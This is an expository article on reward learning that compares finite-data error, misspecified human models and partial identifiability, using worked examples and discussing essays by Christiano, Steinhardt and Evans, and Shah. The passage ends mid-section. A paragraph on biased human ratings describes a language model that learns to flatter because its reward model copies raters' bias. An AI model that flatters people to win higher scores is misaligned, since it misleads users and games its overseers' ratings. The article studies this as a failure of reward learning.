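# Wrong human models, ambiguous rewards and limited data: which limits reward learning most?

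## Three ways an inferred reward can be wrong

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what a person wants from what the person does or chooses. The result is a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions. Engineers then build a system that seeks high scores. They use reward learning because the goals of many complex tasks are hard to write down.

Reward learning has two main forms. Inverse reinforcement learning works from demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of what these can be: records of pilots flying helicopters, physicians choosing treatments or workers deciding between job offers. Economists have done much the same work for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. The other form works from pairwise comparisons. A person marks the better of two responses from a language model, and developers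 fit a reward model whose scores predict such choices.

An inferred reward can be wrong because there was too little data, because the model of how the person acts is false, or because several rewards fit the behaviour equally well even when that model is correct. Researchers disagree about which of these problems limits reward learning most, and the disagreement is hard to follow because a wrong reward looks much the same whatever the cause.

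### States, actions and rewards

Most of the theory uses the same mathematical model of an agent acting over time. At each step, the world is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to every step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the best policies are those with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

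The formulas for human behaviour also use the value of a single action, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

Reward learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a good policy. In Kang's set-up, the data are a log of states, actions and next states, without rewards.

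An engineer who only wants a machine to repeat what a person did under the same conditions could copy the person's policy without inferring a reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that engineers usually infer a reward because the machine may have to act under different dynamics or from different starting points, where they can optimise the reward afresh. How accurate the reward must be also depends on its purpose. A reward that misdescribes the person's intentions is acceptable for imitation as long as it helps the machine copy the person, but not for finding out what the person actually prefers, which is the purpose at issue in the dispute over the three errors.

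### Behaviour is evidence only under an assumption

Suppose a person chooses many times between two options, A and B, and picks A 38% of the time. An observer who assumes people always take the best option must conclude that A and B are equally good, since the person takes both. An observer who assumes people usually take the better option, but not always, will conclude that B is better. But if B is the default, such as a box already ticked on a form, the person may well prefer A and often leave the form as it is.

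The observer's assumption is a human model (a "behavioural model" in the technical papers), a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that every reward-learning method contains one. The same behaviour supports different conclusions under different models. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys peanuts in a flashy package because they were in effect unable to judge the cheaper pack on its merits. A robot that assumes the shopper weighed both packs would infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

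### The three standard human models

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three human models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

The optimality model has the person take only best actions. In every state,

$$P(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

Where several actions tie for best, the model leaves open how often the person takes each of them.

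Boltzmann rationality makes better actions exponentially more likely without ruling out the others:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the noise. Near zero, the person picks almost at random; as $\beta$ grows, behaviour approaches the optimality model. For a single choice between two options with values $v_A$ and $v_B$, the formula reduces to

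$$P(A) = \sigma(\beta (v_A - v_B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. With $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about people who compare the outputs of language models.

In the maximum causal entropy model the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in behaviour:

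$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely; $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. It also has a different action value in place of $Q^*$, the "soft" value, which solves

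$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right].$$

The two models differ in how they account for future mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes makes mistakes but values each action as though they will make none afterwards. The other model uses a soft value, which takes the person's later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with two train journeys, one direct and one with changes that is slightly faster unless the traveller misses a connection. A traveller who never makes mistakes might choose the journey with changes, but one who is prone to error has reason to go direct, and the entropy bonus roughly captures that reason. For a one-off choice, there are no later actions to consider, and the two models are the same when $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

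A human model specifies how reward maps to behaviour, but not the psychology behind it. Kang proves this for the exponential rule. One derivation starts from a person who values randomness. Another starts from a person who always takes what seems best at the moment, but whose valuations include private random shocks drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution. When their scales match, the two accounts give the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices could distinguish them. A learner that assumes the wrong one still infers the same reward.

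### The errors in one notation

Skalse and Abate describe reward learning with four symbols. The person has a true reward function $R^*$. The person's actual way of acting is a function $g$, so that the observable behaviour is $g(R^*)$. The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the inferring, has a human model $f$. It settles on an inferred reward $R_H$ that would produce the observed behaviour if the model were right:

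$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The behaviour can be a policy, a set of choice probabilities or a ranking of possible courses of action, and the notation is the same for all three.

In the example of the ticked box, let the true difference in value be $v_A - v_B = 1$ and let $\beta = 1$. Without a default, the person would choose A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The pull towards the default subtracts 1.5, so the person chooses A with probability $\sigma(1 - 1.5) = \sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. In Xing's general model of human comparisons, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's) equal a default term plus the true difference in value times a factor for how much attention the person pays. In this example, the default term is $-1.5$ and the attention factor is 1.

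Finite-data error arises because the learner knows $g(R^*)$ only from samples. The equation $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$ describes what a learner infers with unlimited data, but an actual learner sees, say, 38 choices of A in 100 and has to estimate the probability behind them. If $q$ is the probability of choosing A, each choice carries information $q(1-q)$ about the log-odds. In this example that is $0.38 \times 0.62$, or about 0.236, so the standard error of the estimated log-odds after $n$ choices is $1/\sqrt{0.236\,n}$, which is 0.21 for 100 choices and 0.02 for 10,000. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the standard error tenfold, and the error approaches zero as $n$ grows.

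Partial identifiability, also called ambiguity, occurs when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ for two different rewards. Both rewards predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data on that behaviour can separate them, even when $f$ is the correct human model. In the example, a learner with the correct model, which includes the pull of 1.5, adds 1.5 to the observed log-odds of $-0.5$ and recovers the true difference of 1, but it can't recover the individual values. Values of 1 for A and 0 for B fit the choices as well as 11 and 10, or $-4$ and $-5$, because only the difference enters the formula.

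Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. A system that only has to choose between A and B for this person can use any of the pairs. A system that has to decide whether to pursue A at a penalty of 5, when doing nothing scores zero, will decline if it has inferred that A is worth 1 and go ahead if it has inferred 11. Skalse and Abate define an application as tolerating a data source's ambiguity if all the rewards the source cannot distinguish lead to the same output in that application.

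The human model also affects how ambiguous the reward remains. If people always took the better option, the person in the example would choose A every time without the default, and a reward difference of 0.01 would fit those choices as well as a difference of 1,000. Under Boltzmann rationality with a known $\beta$, we can infer the size of the difference from how often the person makes mistakes. Hong and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate issue from wrong human models and assume that exactly one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real cases.

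Misspecification occurs when $f$ differs from $g$. For example, a learner that uses the Boltzmann formula and ignores the default solves $\sigma(v_A - v_B) = 0.38$ and finds $v_A - v_B = -0.5$. Both the size and the sign are wrong, so the learner concludes that the person prefers B. Its model still reproduces the observed frequency exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from these choices.

A difference between $f$ and $g$ can do less harm than this. If the pull had been 0.5, the same learner would have inferred a difference of 0.5, which is too small but still puts A ahead. Xing gives the general condition for defaults that act like extra value attached to an option. The fitted reward absorbs the default, and it reverses the ranking of a pair whenever the default is larger than the true difference as the person attends to it. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification in nearly every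 application, because avoiding it would require a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Their theorems therefore characterise which departures of $g$ from $f$ leave the conclusions intact for the standard models.

The learner in the example was given either the right pull or none. If it had to infer the pull from the same choices, its problem would be harder, and misspecification and ambiguity would overlap.

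### What more data does to a learner with a wrong model

Many popular reward learning algorithms use maximum likelihood, which means they choose the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable under the human model. As data accumulate, this estimate converges to the true reward if the model is correct and unambiguous, but to a different reward if the model is wrong.

To say what, statisticians measure how far apart two probability distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For choices among a finite set of options, the divergence of the model's probabilities $f(x)$ from the actual probabilities $g(x)$ is

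$$D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f) = \sum_x g(x) \log \frac{g(x)}{f(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $f$ and $g$ generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short argument for the limit. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of a candidate $f$ approaches the expected value of $\log f(x)$ under the actual distribution $g$. That expected value equals a term that depends only on $g$, minus $D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f)$. The first term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence. Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (*Econometrica*, 1982) gives technical conditions for results of this kind.

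In reward learning, the limit that the inferred reward approaches as data grows is called the pseudo-true reward. It is the reward whose predicted behaviour, under the wrong human model, is closest in KL divergence to what the person really does. The convergence argument requires this closest reward to be unique, but under partial identifiability several rewards can fit equally well. Researchers usually make it unique by convention, for example by fixing one option's value at zero or, as Xing does, by making all the scores sum to zero.

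For the learner that ignores the default, the true reward fits the person's choices worst of three candidates. The true difference of 1 predicts that the person chooses A 73% of the time, which has a divergence of 0.27 from the actual 38%. Equal values predict 50%, with a divergence of 0.03, and a difference of $-0.5$ predicts 38%, with a divergence of zero.

With 100 choices, the learner estimates $-0.5$ with a standard error of 0.21, so a 95% interval runs from about $-0.9$ to $-0.1$. With 10,000 choices, the interval shrinks to between $-0.54$ and $-0.46$. The true value is about 7 standard errors from the estimate in the smaller sample and about 73 in the larger. More data also makes the learner less likely to get the right sign by luck. Chance gives A a majority, and the learner the right sign, about 13% of the time in ten choices but less than 1% of the time in 100. The standard error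 measures only how far the estimate is likely to be from the pseudo-true reward, not how far the pseudo-true reward is from $R^*$.

Considering several hypotheses does not help if they all use the same wrong human model. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which an agent considers only two hypotheses, both false, and its beliefs converge to certainty in whichever has the smaller KL divergence from the truth. Similarly, suppose a learner ignores the pull and initially assigns equal probability to a difference of 1 and a difference of $-0.5$. After 38 choices of A in 100, it puts the odds in favour of $-0.5$ at nearly 500 billion to one.

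A wrong model can always match the choice frequency between two options, but it may not be able to with three. If we add an option C, worth as much as B, and the default pull operates only when A and B appear together, the person chooses A over C 73% of the time, B over C 50% of the time and A over B 38% of the time. No three scores reproduce these frequencies under the Bradley–Terry model, because the pairs with C require A to be 1 above B, while the direct comparison requires it to be 0.5 below. Maximum likelihood gives a difference between these two. If the person answers all three questions equally often and C's value is fixed at zero, the fitted values are about 0.46 for A and 0.48 for B.

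That compromise depends on how often the researcher asks about each pair. If eight questions in ten are about A and B, with the rest divided evenly between the other two pairs, B's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.41. If the researcher never asks about A and B together, the fit is exactly right. Xing proves a general version for choices near 50–50, where the fitted reward is a weighted least-squares fit to the observed log-odds, with weights set by how often each pair comes up. A pseudo-true reward therefore depends on the person, the human model and the way the data are collected, so two teams studying the same person with the same wrong model can converge on different answers.

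### What it means for a problem to bind

The term "binding" comes from optimisation, where a constraint binds if it limits the result. In reward learning, the binding problem is the error that would still limit the result if the other two were reduced. For the learner that ignores the default, misspecification already binds at 100 choices. The wrong model puts the estimate off by 1.5 and sampling adds about 0.2, so the sign would be wrong even with no sampling error. If the learner has the right pull but only ten choices, the standard error is 0.65 on a true difference of 1, so data is the limit for anyone who needs a precise estimate of that difference. With the right pull and 10,000 choices, the estimate is precise enough for most purposes, and ambiguity binds if the task depends on the level of A's value, as it did with the cost of 5. If the task is only to choose between A and B, none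 of the three binds. Which of them is the main problem in reward learning therefore depends on the human models, amounts of data and uses that are typical in practice.

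## The case that modelling human mistakes is the main problem

One way to find out which problem limits reward learning most is to assume that the others are solved. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay that the AI Alignment Forum republished in 2018 in a series on value learning, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposes that a learner has all the data that observing a person could provide. He argues that the learner still could not infer what the person wants, because it could not distinguish the person's mistakes from their other actions.

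He calls reward learning particularly promising, partly because researchers can already build and test systems that use it. But he doubts the underlying assumption that a person is an imperfect rational agent whose real values a learner can separate from the imperfections.

### Goal inference with unlimited data

In the simplified problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. This table eliminates finite-data error, but no real data set could match it, because covering every sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations would take more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The learner must "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers this "easy" problem wide open, and he expects it to stay hard even when the person is making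 fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

The table is enough for prediction, since what the person would do can be looked up. It is also enough for imitation, since a machine that always takes the action in the table will drive, write or trade exactly as well as the person does.

A machine needs a reward when it is supposed to do better than the person, because it must then follow the table of the person's behaviour in some places and depart from it in others. Suppose a parent playing chess with a child leaves the queen where the child can take it. If the parent wants to win, the move is a blunder, and a machine advising the parent should warn against it. If the parent wants the child to win, the move is a good one. The table records the move, but not whether it was a mistake. It also records the parent's answer to the question "Did you mean to do that?", but a parent who did it on purpose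 and wants the child to feel proud would still say no.

The ticked box from the previous section raises the same difficulty. In the full table, the person picks A 38% of the time when B is the default and 73% of the time when there is no default. A learner can predict both frequencies perfectly and still be unable to determine which one reflects the person's preference. The choices without the tick are the better guide if the person leaves the box ticked out of inertia, but the choices with it are better informed if the person reads the tick as a recommendation from someone who knows the products.

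Predictive accuracy can't settle such questions. A human model $f$ and a reward $R$ together predict a table $f(R)$, and the usual test compares this table with what the person really does. Every pair that yields the same table scores equally well, and once the match is exact, the score can't improve. Christiano concludes that the usual standard of machine learning, on which a more accurate model is a better one, leads only to mimicry. Anything inverse reinforcement learning can add comes from its explicit model of the person's mistakes. This error model, which he calls "the main affair", determines which parts of the person's behaviour the machine should discard and which it should keep.

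The argument matters less if machines don't need to outperform people. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Rohin Shah, who compiled the forum's series, gives an economic reason for wanting machines to exceed human performance. He expects that if safe techniques only match it, people will adopt unsafe ones that do better.

### Why the mistakes are hard to model

Most error models in inverse reinforcement learning are simple, such as Gaussian noise added to the learner's observations, or Boltzmann rationality and similar models. Christiano objects that human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with added noise. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises may therefore be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone building a helpful machine wants. He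 expects a full account of how people fall short of their goals to be about as hard to write as a full account of their behaviour.

He thinks enough progress in cognitive science might answer the question, but is more likely to reveal that it was never well defined. In that case, there would be no true reward $R^*$ to recover, even with more data or a better human model.

Introducing his podcast interview with Shah, Daniel Filan (2020) described a dilemma for the designer, who can either assume that people pursue their goals optimally, which is false, or specify exactly how they fall short, which nobody knows. In his recap of the series, Shah considers a third option, inferring the mistakes and the goal together from behaviour. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann rules this out unless the learner makes further assumptions. Shah concludes that a designer who avoids the theorem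 by writing down a specific model of human mistakes risks misspecification, because people are too complicated for any such model to be exactly right.

A hand-written model can still be useful. In his note on another essay in the series, Shah expects an incomplete model of human biases to do better than assuming an optimal human, and says engineers could improve it as they notice failures. But this works only where failures are visible, and the learner that ignored the ticked box fitted the person's choices perfectly, so checking its fit would not have revealed the mistake.

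Christiano also says that existing methods have been good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts that these methods would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

He therefore recommends that researchers working on goal inference for safety pay particular attention to modelling mistakes and to finding policies better than the demonstrator's. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour and good imitations of experts, so he is most interested in what AI safety needs beyond that. He also asks for more theory on the difficulty itself, which might suggest other practical approaches.

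### How a wrong human model misleads

Christiano explains why a learner needs a model of human error, but says little about what happens when that model is bad. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, address this in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the same series. In their examples, the learner is wrong about what the person can do, what the person knows or what the person is planning.

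If a learner believes that someone could have taken an action that was impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it. The shopper with the flashy peanuts is a similar case. Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner watching a video of two pilots, one of whom hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow is evidence of his values depends on the mental process behind it, which the learner never observes. Engineers who use a ready-made program to recognise actions in the video would build in an assumption about what counts as an action without examining it.

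A learner can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. Suppose someone who wants a drink walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A learner that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that someone who keeps resetting forgotten passwords enjoys resetting them.

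Long-term plans are hard to model partly because of the data companies collect. Internet services have short records of many people, which makes it hard to follow any one person's plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that ask different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Services that do follow individuals mostly record what they do online. They may record a student reading course notes, but not the exam or job the reading was for.

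Shah notes that the worry about short records would disappear if the learner had the person's entire policy, as in Christiano's thought experiment. The problem is therefore one of limited data, though more short records wouldn't solve it. But even with the entire policy, the learner could still have false beliefs about the person's options and information.

### An example of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical example in which Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a value of $w = -1$, or waits, which has a value of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer get the reward. The learner knows $w$ and the penalty for delay, and has to infer $R$ from what Alice does. She waits for eight days and works on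 the ninth.

The comparison is between two human models. In the first, "Optimal", Alice chooses the best action apart from an unknown amount of random noise, so the model is closer to Boltzmann rationality than to the strict optimality model. The second, "Possibly Discounting", allows that Alice may instead be a hyperbolic discounter, with an unknown degree of discounting. A hyperbolic discounter marks down future costs and rewards steeply over the first days of delay and more gently after that. In a common formula, the value of anything $d$ days away is divided by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience.

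A calculation with made-up values shows how such a person can care about a task and keep putting it off. Let $k = 1$ and $R = 4$, let the reward arrive two days after the work, and ignore the tiny penalty. On any day before the last, Alice compares

$$\text{working today: } -1 + \frac{4}{1+2} = 0.33, \qquad \text{working tomorrow: } -\frac{1}{1+1} + \frac{4}{1+3} = 0.5.$$

The reward is worth four times the cost to her throughout, but working tomorrow looks better to her than working today, so she waits. She makes the same comparison each day and keeps waiting until the ninth, which is the last day she can work. She works then because 0.33 is more than the zero she would get from giving up.

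By day 6, the learner with the Optimal model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task, meaning that $R$ is smaller than the cost of the work. For someone who cares, working today is always slightly better than working tomorrow, so the model gives waiting a probability of at most one half at any noise level. Waiting can be almost certain for someone who doesn't care, so six waits in a row can favour that explanation by as much as $2^6 = 64$ to one.

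Alice finishes the task on the ninth day. Someone who doesn't care about the task would be unlikely to do it at the last minute, so the learner now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. Its estimate of $R$ returns almost to its prior, with only a slightly higher mean. After nine days of observation, it has learned almost nothing about what the task is worth to Alice, and for much of that time its estimate was wrong with high confidence.

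The learner with the Possibly Discounting model never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. Steinhardt and Evans say a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two learners. This fits the calculation above, in which 19 waits could favour the wrong explanation by more than 500,000 to one by the last day of a 20-day deadline.

Alice's behaviour was invented to represent procrastination, and the second model was given the relevant bias as one of its options. The example shows how a false human model can lead to confident but wrong conclusions from observations, but not how often this happens. Experiments with wrong human models address that question. The second model's advantage was also modest, since it avoided a false conclusion about Alice but did not necessarily determine $R$.

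### Accurate predictions with the wrong goal

In the procrastination example, the Optimal model at least has trouble with the last day. Steinhardt and Evans give another example in which a wrong account of someone's goals predicts behaviour almost perfectly. A person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A system that models the goal, and how the work leads to it, can be right 100% of the time, but if it misjudges even two days, it will be less accurate than the first system.

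The same thing happens when a learner assigns probabilities, as maximum likelihood requires. Suppose the wrong account gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, including the last. The log-likelihood of the whole record is

$$99 \ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 = -5.60.$$

Now suppose the right account has the correct goal but predicts the daily routine less precisely, giving each of the 100 actions a probability of 0.94. Its log-likelihood is $100 \ln 0.94 = -6.19$, which is lower than the wrong account's. The right account fits better only if its daily probability is above about 0.946. At 0.94, the record is 1.8 times as probable under the wrong account, and ten similar records would be about 350 times as probable. A small flaw in the right account is therefore enough to make an account with the wrong goal fit the data better.

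The mistake shows up in predictions when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the wrong account predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work. A machine that used this account to help the person might even give them more boring work.

One might object that a model with the right goal should predict behaviour better when the behaviour is described in more detail. Someone who studies for an exam, for example, reads different things, in a different order, from someone who reads for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable, but they answer with a precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word at the time essentially treated text as a linear sequence, and models with built-in trees did worse. The tree structure mattered mainly in rare cases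 that contributed little to the average score. This precedent concerns only which models predicted best, so a strong enough predictor might still represent a person's goals internally. Someone would then have to find those goals and distinguish them from everything else that drives the person's behaviour.

Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that accurate predictions don't guarantee correct values for a model's unobserved variables. He gives the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. However many points there are, the slope of the best line depends on which part of the curve they come from. Preferences are harder still to infer because no one observes them directly. If people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data leave out the temperature, a model of drink purchases may attribute the preference to something that merely coincides with warm weather.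 It may also estimate the drinks' values as closer together, so that noise can explain the changing choices. Steinhardt notes that a variable labelled "the utility function" in a model need not match people's actual utility function.

For economists who estimate such models, the result can also depend on the estimation method. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) calls misspecification the norm rather than the exception. It studies over-identified models, in which the data provide more conditions than the model has free parameters. When such a model is false, different methods estimate different quantities, whereas under a true model they would differ only in precision. The three options A, B and C from the previous section are a small example, with three choice frequencies and only two free scores. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood puts B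 ahead of A by 0.02, while an ordinary least-squares fit to the log-odds puts them level, at 0.5 each. An analyst who uses only the comparisons with C correctly finds A ahead by 1. Finding this required knowing where the default distorts the choices, and a more accurate fit to all three comparisons would not have revealed it.

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay thinks a capable system would escape the problem by trying other models, just as it would soon stop fitting a straight line to a curve. That works for the curve because the points visibly depart from the line. In the ticked-box example, the choices between A and B show no such mismatch with the model, and neither does the move in the chess example.

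Steinhardt suggests requiring good predictions across many hypothetical situations, including ones in which someone intervenes. This would expose the learner that infers people enjoy boring work. But in the later essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which a model could pass this test and still get a person's values wrong. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse whatever happens. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations. Most people would still not want a machine that assists Bob to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They use their experience of addiction to judge that he smokes without valuing it, and Steinhardt and Evans see no easy way to state that insight as a formal assumption.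 They conclude that standard algorithms would miss Bob's values even with unlimited data from hypothetical situations.

One could object that Bob does value smoking and merely disapproves of valuing it. Then the theory that predicts his behaviour also describes his values, and there is no error to explain. But this objection assumes a view of what values are, and nothing in Bob's behaviour supports that view over the alternative. A learner that adopted it would still be relying on a human model.

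### Whether reflection can stand in for an error model

The most natural objection to Christiano is that his table contains much more than everyday behaviour. It also includes what the person would say after thinking for a month, talking to experts, or trying both options. Steinhardt and Evans report that some writers have proposed treating such choices as a reliable sign of true values. If those writers are right, a learner only has to find the correct rows of the table and predict them, and predictive accuracy becomes a useful standard again.

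The proposal is itself a human model, because it assumes that people make mistakes in what they do but not in what they conclude after enough reflection. Shah observes in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that one can typically recast such schemes as assumptions about mistakes. This assumption may be far better than treating mistakes as random noise, but it can still be false. If Bob is in denial about his health, a month of thought may only give him better excuses. Someone also has to decide how long the reflection lasts, who the advisers are and what happens when a person's considered words conflict with their actions. When Shah wrote, he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts, though he was optimistic about the approach.

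Christiano himself favours a version of this. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he suggests that a system could learn someone's short-term aims and use them to remove errors from the person's own deliberation. Errors in reasoning presumably work against what the person is trying to do at the time, so the system could recognise them without understanding the person's deepest values. An outcome would then count as valuable if the person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. The error model would only have to cover slips that a deliberator would want removed. This also changes the task, because the person's values now come from their deliberation rather than from an analysis of their past behaviour. The argument that behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals is unaffected.

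Another suggestion, from a reader of Christiano's essay, is that where someone's preference is undefined or very uncertain, the machine should fall back on preserving that person's freedom to act, even if this satisfies fewer of their preferences. This works only if the learner can detect when it is uncertain. In the procrastination example, the learner with the wrong model was very confident by day 6, so the fallback would not have applied. Shah makes a related point about systems that maintain several candidate rewards. Once such a system has used all the available information, it maximises an average of the remaining candidates, which is a single function with the same problems as before.

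People infer each other's goals all the time without a written theory of human error. In the discussion under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah says he is unsure why they do this so well. He suggests that people are born with strong assumptions, for instance that others are fairly good at getting what they want. Another commenter suggests that we understand other people by simulating them on our own, very similar brains, and points out that we have more trouble with people whose brains work unusually. If either is right, people already have a usable model of each other, and researchers might be able to copy it into a machine. The model would have human limits, since people often wrongly assume that others think as they do. It also developed for everyday aims, so there is little reason to expect it to work as well for the large decisions Christiano has in mind.

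### Whether imitation is enough

If prediction and imitation are possible without an error model, perhaps engineers should stop there. The Arbital essay makes the best case for modest aims. A system with narrow goals learns that its user wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without creating new ones. It corrects only errors that the user would recognise as errors. Christiano argues that such systems could do more than it first appears. Keeping control of one's AI systems, gaining resources and understanding one's own wishes better are also fairly clear goals, and a machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue them while leaving the final decisions to its user. People with such assistants could make and carry out very sophisticated plans, even though each assistant only helped with short-term aims.

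He thinks safety researchers have dismissed this approach too quickly, but he also explains their doubts. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, people will eventually want to use those plans, and it is unclear whether doing so would be safe unless the machine had learned the person's long-term preferences. The importance of modelling mistakes therefore depends on how far a machine is meant to surpass its user. For an assistant with narrow goals, a rough error model may be enough, and another problem may limit reward learning more.

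Systems trained on human ratings combine imitation with optimisation. A reward model imitates the raters' judgements, and the language model then searches for responses that score as highly as possible. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the same group of forums, discusses the claim that the best predictor of people's ratings also predicts their systematic errors. If raters score responses by quality but add 1.5 points for flattery, a plain response of quality 7 gets 7, and a flattering one of quality 6 gets 7.5. A reward model that predicts these scores perfectly will lead the language model to flatter. The copied bias would be harmless if the reward model were only used to predict ratings, but it does damage when a system optimises against it. One participant in the dialogue says that he doesn't understand the claim and asks for examples, so even people who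 study the problem don't all take it for granted. But it follows from Christiano's reasoning whenever the errors are systematic.

### Whether the argument is really about ambiguity

Steinhardt and Evans regard wrong human models and partial identifiability as related but distinct problems. The chess example may look like partial identifiability, since two accounts of the parent fit the same table. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay reads his examples in a similar way, arguing that the data are too few or not rich enough to determine the hidden quantity.

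In partial identifiability the human model is fixed, but the two explanations of the chess move differ in both the human model and the reward. The parent may want to win and sometimes overlook things, or may want to lose and overlook nothing. If the learner knew that this parent never overlooks a threatened queen, it could infer the goal from the move, so the knowledge it lacks is about how the parent errs.

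A designer can handle that gap by leaving the human model open or by picking one. If the model is open, several combinations of goal and mistake fit the behaviour, and the learner can't choose between them. Picking a model may let the learner reach a single answer, but that answer will be wrong if the model is. Of the two learners who watched Alice, the one with the narrow model was confident in a wrong answer by day 6. The one with the broader model avoided that error by relaxing the false assumption, but it was still unsure.

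Christiano's argument shows that, for a machine meant to outdo its user, observing more behaviour cannot replace knowledge of how people err. It doesn't show that wrong human models do more damage than ambiguity, although people often read it that way, and he measures neither in his essay. He also leaves out a case that matters for the comparison, in which a learner knows exactly how a person errs and has the complete table, but several rewards still fit.

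## The case that ambiguity is the main problem

The core argument for treating ambiguity as the main problem is that neither a better human model nor more data of the same kind can remove it. If the learner had a perfectly accurate human model and unlimited records of what the person does, ambiguity would be the only one of the three errors left.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this ambiguity in 2000, in the paper that first stated the problem of inverse reinforcement learning formally. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything. Any behaviour is then optimal, so a learner that assumes people act optimally can explain whatever it observes by inferring that the person wants nothing. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead rules out this explanation, because a person with nothing to gain would then choose at random, but other rewards are much harder to rule out.

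### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell described one large family of such rewards in 1999. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary score $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change, called potential shaping, adds the discounted potential of each state to the reward when the person enters that state and subtracts the same amount when they leave. Over a whole path, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the person did not choose. The best policies therefore stay the same, whatever the transition dynamics.

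Suppose a commuter is either at home or at the office, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The office reward is 1 for each step spent staying at the office and 0 for everything else. Giving the office a potential of 10 and home a potential of 0 produces a trip reward that looks very different.

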